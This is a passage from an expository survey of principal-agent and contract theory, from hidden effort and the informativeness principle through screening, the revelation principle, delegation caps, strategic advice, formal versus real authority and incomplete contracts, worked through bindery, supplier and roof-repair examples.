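| Repairer's utility | 0 | 3/4 |
| Weighted welfare | 3/4 | 9/16 |

The repairer is better off when the owner can't see his effort, since he works half as hard for slightly more money. This is because the example fixes the weight given to his welfare. If it instead fixed what he could get elsewhere, the owner would bear the whole loss.

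The repairer's pay rises increasingly steeply with running time. He gets 1/16 if the machine fails at once, 1/4 if it lasts for the average time and 25/16 if it lasts four times as long. About one machine in twenty runs for more than 1.5 units. Beyond that point, each further unit adds more than 1 to his pay, so the owner would prefer the machine to stop. Holmström admitted that this curve may seem surprising for a risk-averse agent. Other assumptions produce straight lines, curves that flatten or even curves with two peaks. The example is therefore stronger evidence that hidden effort is costly than it is for giving repairers steeply rising pay.

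### What else pay should depend on

Suppose the machine can also stop because a part the repairer doesn't control fails. Holmström compared an owner who can tell which part failed with one who can't. For example, suppose the other part also lasts 1/2 on average, and consider only what it costs the owner to obtain an effort of 1/2.

| What the owner observes | Repairer's pay | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
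| Running time only | 4*x*² | 1/2 |
| Running time and which part failed | *x*² if his part, (*x* + 1/2)² if the other | 3/8 |
| Effort | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The repairer is equally well off in each row. Risk adds 1/4 to the owner's cost if she sees only the running time. It adds 1/8 if she also knows which part failed, because she can then pay him more after failures that weren't his fault.

Holmström generalised this to what economists call the informativeness principle, and Steven Shavell published a similar result in the same year. An additional signal *y* allows a better contract if and only if it carries information about effort that the result *x* doesn't already contain. The signal is worthless when the joint probability of *x* and *y* splits into two parts,

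*f*(*x*, *y* | *e*) = *g*(*x* | *e*) · *h*(*y* | *x*),

because then, for any given result, effort has no effect on the chance of seeing *y*.

The principal can choose how much pay depends on a noisy signal. If she halves a small bonus tied to the signal, she halves the incentive but cuts the cost of the added risk to about a quarter. A small enough bonus therefore does more good than harm, however noisy the signal. Holmström concluded that even the most casual supervision can benefit both sides.

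The principle gives a reason for insurance deductibles that, unlike Arrow's, rests on moral hazard. If precautions affect the chance of a fire but not the damage it does, only the occurrence of a fire is evidence of carelessness. An insurer who doesn't mind risk should therefore charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest. If the earlier shopkeeper's fire losses averaged 100,000 but varied in size, a fixed deductible of about 33,000 would give her about the same incentive as bearing a third of every loss, while exposing her to less risk.

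Other agents' results can also be informative. If a bad batch of paper jams folding machines all over town, the owner can infer from breakdowns at other binderies that her repairer probably wasn't to blame. He has no control over those machines, so paying him according to how they fare seems to violate a common accounting rule that people should answer only for what they control. Holmström reinterprets the rule to mean that pay should depend on the most informative measure available. Taking the other machines into account helps to remove luck from the measure of the repairer's work. Critics of executive pay have used the same argument against letting chief executives profit from a rising market.

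Basing pay on comparisons also creates problems. Colleagues whose pay depends on outperforming each other have less reason to help one another and may collude. Oil executives decide how much to invest based partly on oil prices, so removing all the effects of those prices from their pay would distort these decisions. These problems don't appear in a model with one kind of effort.

Holmström's principle doesn't show how much a signal is worth, which matters if collecting it costs money. He pointed out that a principal can save money by investigating only after bad results or by checking at random, since both still give her information. She can also gain from a complicated signal reduced to a simple pass or fail. He thought the principle explained why so many contracts have separate terms for strikes, accidents and natural disasters. But a simple contract isn't necessarily a mistake, because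 writing and verifying such terms carries the costs Arrow described. The principle also doesn't always hold if the principal has already limited herself to simple contracts, such as pay that rises in a straight line with output.

### Rare, severe punishment

The pay rule breaks down even in the ordinary case where output is effort plus a normally distributed error. As results get worse, the ratio *fL*/*fH* grows without limit, so the right side of the rule eventually becomes negative. The left side is always positive, so no contract satisfies the rule. Mirrlees (1999) showed why in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, written in 1975. The principal can get as close as she likes to the first best but can never reach it, so every contract can be improved on.

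She does this by paying a flat wage unless the result falls below a very low cut-off, when she imposes a very severe punishment. In an invented example, average output is 1 if the agent works and 0 if he slacks, with a standard deviation of 1. The punishment at each cut-off is just large enough to make him work. The last two columns give utility in multiples of the utility he loses by working.

| Cut-off | Chance of punishment if he works | Chance if he slacks | Punishment | Average burden if he works |
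|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 50% | 2.9 | 0.46 |
| −2 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47 | 0.063 |
| −4 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 32,000 | 0.009 |

At the lowest cut-off, a slacker is about 110 times as likely to be caught as a worker is to be punished by mistake. The worker needs little extra pay to accept so small a risk, but the threat still makes him work.

Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. It requires unlimited punishments, but most principals can do little worse than dismiss someone or take his savings. The scheme also depends on knowing the exact odds of events that almost never happen. With Student's *t* distribution, which resembles the bell curve but makes extreme results more common, the most extreme results, good or bad, provide almost no evidence about effort. A hard worker is then almost as likely as a slacker to produce a disastrous result, so a distant cut-off is useless.

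Holmström's own objection is that the agent in the model can only choose average output, once and for all. A real salesman with a monthly target can see how he is doing during the month. If he has already met the target, or has no chance of meeting it, a scheme with a single cut-off gives him good reason to push sales into the following month.

### A short cut and its replacement

If effort can take any value, the incentive constraint compares the intended effort with infinitely many alternatives. Most early writers, including Holmström in 1979, used a shortcut called the first-order approach. They required only that the agent couldn't gain by working slightly more or slightly less, so that the slope of his utility with respect to effort is zero. Mirrlees showed that this can give the wrong answer, because the agent may prefer a very different level of effort.

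For example, suppose a researcher who puts in effort *e*, between 0 and 1, has a success probability of 3*e*² − 2*e*³, so extra effort helps most in the middle of the range and little near either end. Effort lowers his utility by 126 per unit, and the principal wants an effort of 0.7. With a bonus for success worth 100 to him, the slope of his utility is zero at 0.7, and nearby efforts are worse. But at 0.7 the bonus adds 78.4 to his expected utility and the effort takes away 88.2, so he would rather do nothing. No bonus will get him to choose 0.7, because he starts to work only when the bonus reaches 112, and then he chooses at least 0.75.

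Holmström knew about the problem and regretted that he had to leave it unsolved in general. It does not arise for his repairer, because the repairer's expected utility under the second-best contract, *e* + 1/2 − *e*², has a single peak at *e* = 1/2.

Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, found a way to keep every comparison. They split the problem into two steps. For each effort, the principal finds the cheapest contract that would bring it about, and then she picks the effort that leaves her with the most after pay. The cheapest contract is easier to find if she chooses how much utility to give the agent after each result, rather than how much money. Let *h(v)* be the money it takes to give him utility *v*. In the bindery, write *v₁* for his utility from pay when the machine runs and *v₀* when it breaks down, and *c* for the utility cost of care. The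 owner then solves

minimise 0.8*h*(*v₁*) + 0.2*h*(*v₀*), subject to

0.8*v₁* + 0.2*v₀* − *c* ≥ *R*, and

0.6(*v₁* − *v₀*) ≥ *c*.

If the repairer could also do a hasty job that costs him *c′* and keeps the machine running five months in ten, she would add one more condition, 0.3(*v₁* − *v₀*) ≥ *c* − *c′*. All these conditions are linear, and *h* curves upwards because each extra unit of utility costs more money than the last. This makes the problem a convex programming problem, so any contract that no small change can improve is the best contract overall.

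The method requires that the agent's attitude to gambles over money doesn't depend on how hard he works, and it best suits problems with a limited list of efforts and results. It solves each particular problem reliably but yields fewer general formulas, so the short cut has remained popular. Later theorists looked for conditions under which the short cut is valid. Those William Rogerson gave in 1985 in effect require diminishing returns to effort throughout, and they exclude the normal distribution.

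Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, argue that the first-order approach works much more often than economists had believed. In their model, pay can't be negative. If the agent has poor alternatives, the best contract pays nothing until output is quite high, so he is tempted to give up. If he has better alternatives, the principal has to pay him more, and pay starts at lower levels of output. He then loses more pay by giving up, and as his alternatives improve, the principal eventually only has to worry about small changes in effort. They prove that the approach is valid once the agent's outside option is good enough, provided that he is sufficiently risk-averse and the distribution of output behaves well at the low end.

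In their main example, output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $50,000. The short cut fails for an agent whose outside option is worth minus $1,000 but works at every positive value they show, up to $50,000. Because the theorem doesn't establish how good the outside option must be in practice, they also tested 25 specifications numerically. Except in those using Student's *t* distribution, which they included as a hard case, the short cut worked whenever the outside option was above a threshold. That threshold was at most slightly above what a principal would pay an agent who had to work for her.

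This is consistent with earlier theorists' pessimism, because they wanted conditions that would hold however poor the agent's alternatives were. But it suggests that many results that relied on the short cut are more reliable than they seemed, at least for a single kind of effort. Grossman and Hart's method is still the safer choice for agents with no good alternatives.

### Signals when the agent has several ways to shirk

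Holmström's proof of the informativeness principle relies on the same short cut. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2019) shows how the principle can fail without it. A manager may invest in a sound project, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a pet project that will probably fail. Records of his office hours help show whether he shirked. But if the real temptation is the pet project, he will be in the office whichever project he chooses, and the records are worth nothing to the firm. An audit of his investments would be more useful.

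Even a signal that bears on every kind of misconduct can be worthless. In another of their examples, the agent can shirk in two equally tempting ways. After a good result, one value of the signal is evidence against the first way, and the other is equally strong evidence against the second. A bonus tied to either value deters one kind of shirking and encourages the other by the same amount, so the best contract ignores the signal. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that this happens only by exact coincidence. Almost any small change in the probabilities or in the agent's preferences makes the signal valuable again. The principle therefore holds in a stricter form. Apart from such coincidences, a signal is valuable if it helps to distinguish the desired action from every alternative.

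The principle also can't settle a choice between two different measures, because it only covers adding information to an existing measure. The statistician David Blackwell had shown in the 1950s that a source of information is at least as good for every decision as a scrambled version of it. Grossman and Hart showed that the same holds for motivating an agent. In 1982 Holmström described it as an open question whether principals can rank two measures only if one is a scrambled version of the other.

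Xia (2026), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, answers that it need not be. In one example, a firm wants a worker to steer a project towards one of two outcomes but can't see the outcome directly. It can use a report that is right 70% of the time, or one that is blank half the time and right 80% of the time when it isn't blank. Suppose the worker doesn't mind risk, pay can't be negative, and the bonus must raise his average pay by 2 if he steers towards the desired outcome rather than the other. With the 70% report, the firm needs a bonus of 5 and pays 3.5 on average. With the report that is sometimes blank, it needs a bonus of about 6.7 but pays only about 2.7 on average, because it pays only on stronger evidence. If the firm can't afford a bonus above 5, only the 70% report works.

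So neither report is better in every case. A third report, which always includes an outcome and labels the evidence strong or weak, is at least as good as either, because the firm can ignore the label to recover the 70% report or treat weak evidence as a blank to recover the other.

With only two outcomes, Xia's test for whether one measure never costs more than another is the same as Blackwell's. With more outcomes, Xia's test can rank some pairs that Blackwell's cannot. The better measure must be able to reproduce every pattern of rewards across outcomes that the other can produce with payments between zero and a fixed maximum. Like Grossman and Hart's method, the test assumes that working harder doesn't change the agent's attitude to risk. Gjesdal found an example without that assumption in which making the agent's pay partly random left both sides better off.

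## Delegating to someone who knows more, 1971 to 2008

The bindery owner watched her repairer fit the new motor but still couldn't tell whether the old one was worn out. In the 1970s economists began working out how much of an agent's private knowledge a principal can get him to reveal, and what it costs her.

Mirrlees, who gave the theory of hidden effort its standard form, had already studied hidden ability. His 1971 article *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation* concerns a government that would like to tax people according to what they could earn but sees only what they do earn. Suppose a surgeon can make 100 an hour and a nurse 25. If the tax on high incomes is too heavy, the surgeon may prefer to work a quarter of the nurse's hours, earning the same income and paying the same tax. So when the government sets the tax on surgeons, it has to consider whether they would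 rather earn a nurse's income. Its tax schedule works as a menu in which each item pairs an income with take-home pay. Economists use the term screening for designing a menu so that people with different private information choose different items.

### The price of a supplier's secret

Laffont and Martimort explain screening with the example of a buyer who orders goods from a supplier whose costs she doesn't know. Suppose *q* units are worth 10*q* − *q*²/2 to her, so each further unit is worth less than the one before. Each unit costs the supplier either 2 or 4 to make, with equal probability. He knows which, and he will accept any contract that covers his costs.

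If the buyer also knew the supplier's cost, she would keep ordering until the last unit was worth only what it cost to make. She would buy 8 units from a low-cost supplier for a total of 16, or 6 units from a high-cost supplier for a total of 24. She would gain 32 in the first case and 18 in the second, or 25 on average.

Now suppose the buyer doesn't know the supplier's costs and offers both contracts. A low-cost supplier makes no profit on the contract meant for him. But 6 units cost him only 12, so he can pose as a high-cost supplier, collect 24 and keep 12. To get 8 units from him, she must pay at least 28, which also leaves him 12. A high-cost supplier won't take that contract, because 8 units would cost him 32. The buyer now gains 20 from a low-cost supplier or 18 from a high-cost one, an average of 19.

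She can do better by making the high-cost contract less tempting to a low-cost supplier. He would save 2 on every unit in that contract, so each unit she removes from it lets her pay him 2 less. Going from 6 units to 5 loses only 0.5 of the gains from trade with a high-cost supplier, and going from 5 to 4 loses another 1.5. Going from 4 to 3 would lose 2.5, so she stops at 4.

| | Low-cost contract | High-cost contract | Low-cost supplier's profit | Buyer's average gain |
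|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer knows the cost | 8 for 16 | 6 for 24 | 0 | 25 |
| Cost hidden, same quantities | 8 for 28 | 6 for 24 | 12 | 19 |
| Cost hidden, best menu | 8 for 24 | 4 for 16 | 8 | 20 |
| Cost hidden, low-cost supplier only | 8 for 16 | none | 0 | 16 |

The low-cost supplier's profit of 8 under the best menu is an information rent, the amount an agent keeps because of what he alone knows. A high-cost supplier gets no rent, since he would lose money by posing as a low-cost one. Not knowing the supplier's cost leaves the buyer 5 worse off on average. Of this, 4 is rent and 1 is lost because half the time she forgoes two units that together are worth 10 to her and would cost 8 to make.

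The size of the cut depends on the odds. If *p* is the chance that the supplier's cost is low, the buyer should order from a high-cost supplier until the last unit is worth

4 + 2*p*/(1 − *p*).

The first term is what the unit costs to make. The second is what it adds to the low-cost supplier's rent, adjusted for how often the buyer meets each kind of supplier. With equal odds the total is 6, which is what a fourth unit is worth to her, so she buys four units from a high-cost supplier. If low-cost suppliers make up three quarters of the market or more, she should buy nothing from high-cost suppliers, even though she could trade with them at a profit. The low-cost quantity stays at 8 throughout because there is no cheaper supplier who might take that contract.

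A buyer who turns away a worthwhile supplier may therefore be acting sensibly. Laffont and Martimort add that her menu gives a government no efficiency reason to intervene. The government wouldn't know the supplier's costs either, so it could increase the quantities only by letting him keep more of the buyer's money.

The best menu works only if the buyer sticks to it. Once a supplier has picked the 4-unit contract, the buyer knows his costs are high, and both would gain if she ordered two more units for 9. But if a low-cost supplier expected that offer, he would pick the 4-unit contract too. She therefore has to commit in advance to not making it, even though holding back will look pointless by then, like the deduction for a breakdown that wasn't the repairer's fault.

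Timing also matters, because hidden information causes no loss if the two sign before the supplier learns his cost and he doesn't mind risk. He can pay the buyer 25 up front in return for her promise to pay him the full value of whatever he delivers. He then chooses the efficient quantity for his own sake, and ends up 7 ahead if his cost is low and 7 behind if it is high. The buyer gets 25 either way. This is the same arrangement as the rented folding machine, and it fails for the same reason if the supplier can't bear the loss or a court won't hold him to the contract.

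Some information is useless to the buyer even though the supplier would happily act on it. If the high-cost supplier does better work, so that *q* of his units are worth 13*q* − *q*²/2, the buyer would like 9 units from him and 8 from the low-cost supplier. No menu of contracts can achieve this, because any payment that persuades a high-cost supplier to make a ninth unit is even more attractive to someone who can make it for half the cost. If more than two-thirds of suppliers are high-cost, she does best by offering everyone the same contract.

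### Asking and being told the truth

So far the buyer has only offered menus with one contract for each kind of supplier. She could not do better with a longer menu, a questionnaire or several rounds of haggling. The revelation principle states that whatever a principal can achieve by any procedure, she can also achieve by asking the agent for his information and giving him no reason to lie.

To prove this, suppose that haggling would lead to one deal for a low-cost supplier and another for a high-cost supplier. The buyer could instead ask the supplier his cost at the start and promise him the deal his kind would have reached. A supplier who lies gets the deal he could have got by haggling like the other kind, which he had already chosen not to do. So he may as well tell the truth, and the outcome is the same as before. With two kinds of supplier, a menu of two contracts is therefore enough.

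This makes the theorist's job much easier, but it doesn't show that agents are honest. The low-cost supplier tells the truth because the buyer pays him 8 to do so. The principle also assumes that the buyer can commit in advance to how she will use his answer, and that complicated answers take no effort to give. If she can't commit, haggling may work better than asking him directly.

According to Laffont and Martimort, statisticians had come across part of the problem by 1952, when they looked for payment formulas that would lead forecasters to report the probabilities they actually believed. Allan Gibbard indirectly proved one version of the revelation principle in 1973, in work on voting, and several economists extended it over the next six years. The principle covers agents with hidden choices as well as hidden knowledge. In *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (Liu,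 2025), for example, the agent reports his type and receives both a contract and a recommended action.

The name first appeared in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982). In the paper, a regulator asks a monopolist what its costs are, then sets its price and subsidy according to the answer. If consumers value the product as the buyer above does, then under the best menu a firm that reports a cost of 2 charges 2 and receives a subsidy of 8. A firm that reports a cost of 4 must charge 6 and pay 8 in tax, and consumers buy 4 units at that price. The regulator sets the high price to stop low-cost firms from claiming high costs, although it looks like monopoly abuse.

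Baron and Myerson's regulator may also care about the firm's profit. If she counts it half as much as consumers' gains, she minds the firm's rent less, so she lowers the high-cost firm's price from 6 to 5. If she counts both equally, she sets every price at cost and doesn't mind how much the firm keeps. Two regulators with the same information can therefore reasonably disagree about the right price. Regulators who disagree about the odds will also choose different menus. Guo and Shmaya (2025) study a regulator who has no estimate of the odds and wants a policy that works fairly well in all circumstances.

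All of this assumes that the regulator can tax and subsidise. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, studied a regulator who can do neither and found conditions under which her best policy is a price cap. The firm can then charge any price up to the cap, whatever its costs.

### Permission instead of payment

Many principals are in the same position as the regulator who can't pay. Arve and Honryo point out in *Delegation and Communication* (2015) that a manager's wage may depend on the firm's profit, but never directly on each smaller decision the manager makes. Holmström proposed another way to control such an agent, first in 1977 and then in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). The principal announces a set of permitted actions, and the agent may take any of them without asking.

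Principals often let agents choose only from a permitted set of actions. The economist Andreas Kleiner mentions the powers that the US Congress gives to federal agencies and the freedom that firms give managers over investment. In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2011) apply the same idea to a judge who limits the verdicts open to a jury.

Suppose the bindery's roof needs repair. The right amount to spend, *z*, could be anything from 0 to 1 (in units of 100,000), with every amount equally likely. A surveyor can see *z*, but the owner can't. The owner wants to spend exactly *z*, while the surveyor wants to spend *z* + 0.1, because he worries about leaks and it isn't his money. Each person's loss is the square of the gap between the amount spent and the amount they wanted.

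If the owner decides alone, she spends 0.5, and her loss averages 1/12, or about 0.083. She does much better if she lets the surveyor spend whatever he likes. He always spends 0.1 too much, so her loss is only 0.1², or 0.010.

She does slightly better with a cap. A cap of *c* stops the surveyor whenever *z* is above *c* − 0.1. All the owner can infer from the fact that he has hit the cap is that *z* lies somewhere between *c* − 0.1 and 1, and her best guess is the midpoint of that range. So the best cap is the one that equals this midpoint:

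*c* = (*c* − 0.1 + 1)/2, which gives *c* = 0.9.

In four cases out of five the surveyor spends 0.1 too much, as before. In the rest he spends 0.9 on a roof that needs between 0.8 and 1, and the average loss is 0.0033. The overall average loss is 0.0087. A tighter cap of 0.8 would raise it back to 0.010, because it would force him to spend too little on the worst roofs.

For any bias *b* below 0.5, the best cap is 1 − *b* and the loss is *b*²(1 − 4*b*/3). Arve and Honryo derive this formula from work by Melumad and Shibano, who showed in 1991 that a more complicated set of permitted actions does no better in this case. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek worked out the best permitted set for a much wider range of cases. That set can have gaps, but they showed that a single unbroken range is enough if the two sides' preferences are close.

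The roof example assumes a squared loss and a constant bias. *Random Cap* (2026), which studies principals who set the cap at random, makes the same assumptions and describes the constant bias as the more restrictive economically. A surveyor might instead spend too little on sound roofs, because small jobs bore him, and too much on bad ones. The owner might then need a floor as well as a cap.

### Why advice loses detail

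The owner could also keep the decision and ask the surveyor for a figure. If she took it at face value, he would add 0.1. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, he would add 0.2, and so on, so she can't believe any exact figure. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an adviser can still convey some information, in effect by reporting only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Under further assumptions, his advice is more informative the closer the two sides' preferences are. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in the proof that such outcomes exist, but the theorem still holds.

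With a bias of 0.1, the surveyor can usefully say only "small job" or "big job". He says "small" if *z* is below 0.3, and the owner spends 0.15. Otherwise he says "big" and she spends 0.65. If *z* is exactly 0.3 he would like to spend 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so he doesn't care which he says. If *z* is 0.25 he would like 0.35. He can't ask for a little extra, and 0.65 is further from what he wants than 0.15 is, so he tells the truth. The owner's average loss is

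(0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 ≈ 0.031.

The ranges can't be equal. If the dividing line were at 0.5, the owner would spend 0.25 or 0.75, and a surveyor who saw that *z* was 0.45 would say "big". To prevent this, each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. Three ranges would therefore need a total length of more than 1.2, but only 1 is available. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two won't fit, and the surveyor's advice is worthless.

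A neutral mediator hardly helps. Goltsman and colleagues showed in 2009 that if the surveyor reports to a mediator, who then recommends an amount to the owner, the best possible arrangement leaves a loss of *b*(1 − *b*)/3, where *b* is the bias. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) compares this with plain advice and finds that the two are equally good at certain levels of bias, including 1/8. With a mediator, the loss grows fastest when the bias is small. It rises from 0 to 0.030 as the bias goes from 0 to 0.1, but by only about 0.003 as the bias goes from 0.4 to 0.5.

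### Who should decide

In Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), the principal prefers handing over the decision to asking for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large compared with her own uncertainty. The table illustrates this with the roof example, giving the owner's average loss on the assumption that advice is as informative as it can be.

| Surveyor's bias | Owner decides alone | Advice | Full freedom | Best cap |
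|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Giving the surveyor full freedom is better than asking for his advice whenever the advice is worth having. His bias makes the owner worse off either way, but if she keeps the decision she also loses the detail of what he knows. Full freedom becomes worse than deciding alone when the square of the bias exceeds 1/12, or a bias of about 0.29. A well-chosen cap on his spending is never worse than deciding alone, but it tightens as the bias grows. At a bias of 0.5, the surveyor wants to spend at least 0.5 even on a perfect roof, so he always spends the full cap of 0.5, which is what the owner would have spent without him.

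Advice can also fail if the owner expects it to be useless, because she then ignores the surveyor and he has no reason to say anything useful. Ilinov and colleagues (2022) note in *Optimally Biased Expertise* that advice always carries this risk, while delegation has only one outcome. But they also explain why the roof example may overstate the advantage of delegation. The owner can adjust her spending by any amount, so even a slight bias gives her a reason to depart from the surveyor's recommendation. If she could only patch the roof or replace it, a slightly biased surveyor would usually recommend what she wanted anyway. She could then follow his recommendation, and it would make no difference who had the final say.

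Dessein also found that the principal sometimes does best with a compromise, giving the decision to an intermediary instead of the expert. Another compromise, keeping a veto, usually makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

A cap is useful only if the owner refuses to renegotiate it. Suppose the surveyor can prove how bad the roof is and that, if he does, he and the owner agree on an amount together. Arve and Honryo show that he will then come back to her whenever the cap limits him, and that no real delegation survives. If they split the difference, however, she overspends by 0.05 and loses 0.0025, which is less than under any cap. If he always wins the argument, her loss is again 0.010, and she would have done better to be unavailable. Arve and Honryo also find that an owner with two identical agents does best to talk to one about everything, so that the other knows she has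 no time for him and that he really can decide for himself.

The owner could also pay the surveyor in a way that aligns their interests. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, found that a contract can align the two sides completely, but that paying for full alignment is never the best choice. A likely reason is that, under squared loss, a very small bias does the owner almost no harm, so removing it brings little benefit but still costs money.

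### Formal and real authority

The surveyor in these examples knows the state of the roof without having to investigate. When experts have to find things out, the choice of who decides also affects what they learn. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied an expert who chooses what to investigate. If he has the final say, he finds out only which action is best for him. If he has to persuade someone else, she will discount advice based on that kind of information, so he may do better to learn things that are useful to both of them. When he does, she is better off asking for his advice than delegating, the reverse of Dessein's result.

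The principal can also design the permitted set to get the agent to gather information. A surveyor who hadn't inspected the roof would want to spend about 0.6, the average need plus his bias. Ball and Gao (2024) show that the principal may want to forbid a range of intermediate actions, so that an agent who stays uninformed can't choose the one he would prefer. The cap still limits the effect of his bias when he learns that a high amount is justified.

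Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a theory of who controls organisations around the effort people make to learn. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. Shareholders can overrule a board, the board can overrule the managers, and so on down. But people with the right to overrule often approve what those below them propose, because those below know more and want roughly the same things.

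In their model, an owner and a manager choose among projects that all look alike until someone investigates. Some would be disastrous, so nobody picks one blindly. An owner with formal authority chooses the project she likes best if she has done her own research, and otherwise accepts the manager's proposal. The manager gets nothing from his research when she overrules him, so the more she investigates, the less he investigates.

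Here is an example with invented numbers. The owner's favourite project is worth 100 to her and, on average, 30 to the manager. The manager's favourite is worth 100 to him and, on average, 80 to her. Investigating hard enough to have a chance *e* of learning about the projects costs him 50*e*². If he has formal authority, he picks his own favourite when he is informed and takes her suggestion when only she is. The owner's gains in the table don't include the cost of her own research.

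| Chance that owner is informed | Manager informed, owner has authority | Owner's average gain | Manager informed, manager has authority | Owner's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| 20% | 80% | 71 | 94% | 76 |
| 40% | 60% | 69 | 88% | 75 |
| 80% | 20% | 83 | 76% | 80 |

An owner who keeps authority and is informed 40 percent of the time does worse than one who knows nothing, even if her information is free. She chooses better when she is informed, but the manager has so little reason to investigate that often neither of them knows anything. Her knowledge makes up for his lost effort only when she is informed more than three quarters of the time. She does better to hand over authority than to keep it if she is informed less than 72 percent of the time.

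The owner can't get the same result by promising not to interfere, because her subordinate knows she will want to overrule him when she finds that her favourite project is worth 20 more to her than his. She can instead irrevocably hand over the right to decide, or arrange to be too busy to check. Aghion and Tirole suggest that firms may benefit from giving each boss many subordinates, because an overloaded boss is less likely to interfere. Urgent decisions and a reputation for stepping in only on important matters have a similar effect.

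An intermediate arrangement lets the agent act without approval but makes it difficult for the principal to reverse him, so she does so only when a great deal is at stake. Aghion and Tirole compare such a reversal to impeaching a president or taking over a company to remove its managers.

The usual advice to monitor agents still holds when the principal knows what the agent should do. The owner who inspects the sealed housing knows the bearings should be greased, so more inspection gives the repairer more reason to grease them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, nobody knows in advance which project is right, and the owner's research replaces the manager's instead of testing it. An owner who supervises the manager as closely as the repairer will therefore get few new ideas.

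Authority also affects what people tell their superiors. Suppose the manager knows something that would make the owner's research easier. If he has formal authority, he benefits from telling her, because he can use her suggestion when he learns nothing himself. If she has authority, he gets 30 when she is informed, but when she is uninformed he can get 100 if he is informed himself. If he is 80 percent likely to be informed, he gets 80 on average when she is uninformed, so he keeps quiet. The effect can reverse if the two want nearly the same thing and explaining takes some effort.

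Aghion and Tirole thought their theory fitted what firms do. A division often controls its own manufacturing and purchasing, which mostly affect that division, while headquarters usually keeps control of long-term investment, advertising and bargaining with unions, where a division's choice can hurt the rest of the firm. Headquarters should also keep decisions about the activities it knows best from experience. Other theories could also explain these broad patterns, and Aghion and Tirole said only more thorough studies could settle the matter.

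For most of the article they assume that the manager's pay is fixed, so money can't substitute for authority. They also assume that nobody can describe the projects well enough in advance to write them into a contract, so the parties can agree only on who will choose.

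## Instructions that cannot cover every case, 1951 to 2012

Most real agreements have gaps like the one in Aghion and Tirole's model. In *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) gives the example of the US Department of State, whose mandate is "promoting the long-range security and well-being of the United States". The mandate doesn't list the events the department might face or what it should do about them.

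There are four common reasons for such gaps. One is that nobody thought of the case. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, distinguish this from thinking of a case and dismissing it as impossible. If someone has overlooked an event, mentioning that it might or might not happen can change her decision. The bindery owner would have added a sentence about the music teacher if anyone had asked her about noise. Dekel and colleagues think people could usually foresee such cases if they took enough time, but don't take that time.

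In other cases people know that something will come up but can't describe it. A firm that pays for research wants a useful invention, but the research is needed to find out what that invention is. Some cases are easy to describe but so numerous that listing them all would cost more than it saved. Others are easy to describe but impossible to prove in court, like the waiter's failure to smile.

These reasons call for different remedies. More time to think helps with unforeseen cases, and so does a shorter contract, because the near future is easier to foresee. Waiting helps with an invention nobody can describe yet, because the parties can describe it once it exists, but none of these remedies helps much with a waiter's manners.

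Tirole's discussion of patents combines two of the reasons. A patent gives an inventor a monopoly, which keeps prices high. It would be better to pay the inventor a prize and let everyone use the invention cheaply. But it is hard to describe in advance what would make an invention valuable, and people don't trust a judge to put a value on it afterwards.

### Agreeing to take orders

An employer can deal with gaps by giving instructions later. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) compared a sales contract with an employment contract, in which the worker agrees to accept the employer's orders within limits. He worked out when people would prefer the employment contract and how far the employer's authority should extend.

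In an invented example, the bindery owner needs an assistant for one day next month. Folding and deliveries are equally likely to be the urgent job, and she won't know which it is until that morning. The urgent job is worth 100 to her and the other is worth 40. The assistant needs a wage of at least 30 to make up for the effort of either job. If they settle on a job now, she pays 30 for work worth 70 on average. If he agrees to do whichever job she picks that morning, she gets work worth 100 for the same wage.

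Now suppose she could also send him up a ladder to clear the gutters. This is worth 110 to her on any day, but he hates heights and would need at least 90 to do it. If their agreement allows it, she will always choose the gutters, because she pays the same wage whatever he does. He would foresee this and ask for 90, which would leave her with 20 instead of 70. She therefore does better to limit her own choices by giving up the right to send him up the ladder, whereas Holmström's principal limits the agent's choices.

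Authority alone doesn't explain why people form firms, because a contract between two separate companies can also give one of them authority. For example, it can let the buyer choose how many units to order at agreed prices. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalls that he and Sanford Grossman ran into this difficulty in 1983 and wanted to know why a company would ever buy its supplier when it could sign a contract like that.

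### Bargaining after the parties are committed

The economist Oliver Williamson studied what happens after people commit to each other. Before a power plant is built, its owner can choose among many coal mines. Once the plant stands next to one of them, bringing in coal from elsewhere may be very expensive. Williamson called this shift from competition to dependence the "fundamental transformation". If the contract fails to settle who gets what, the two sides may waste money and goodwill fighting over it. Williamson thought putting the plant and the mine under one owner could reduce this waste.

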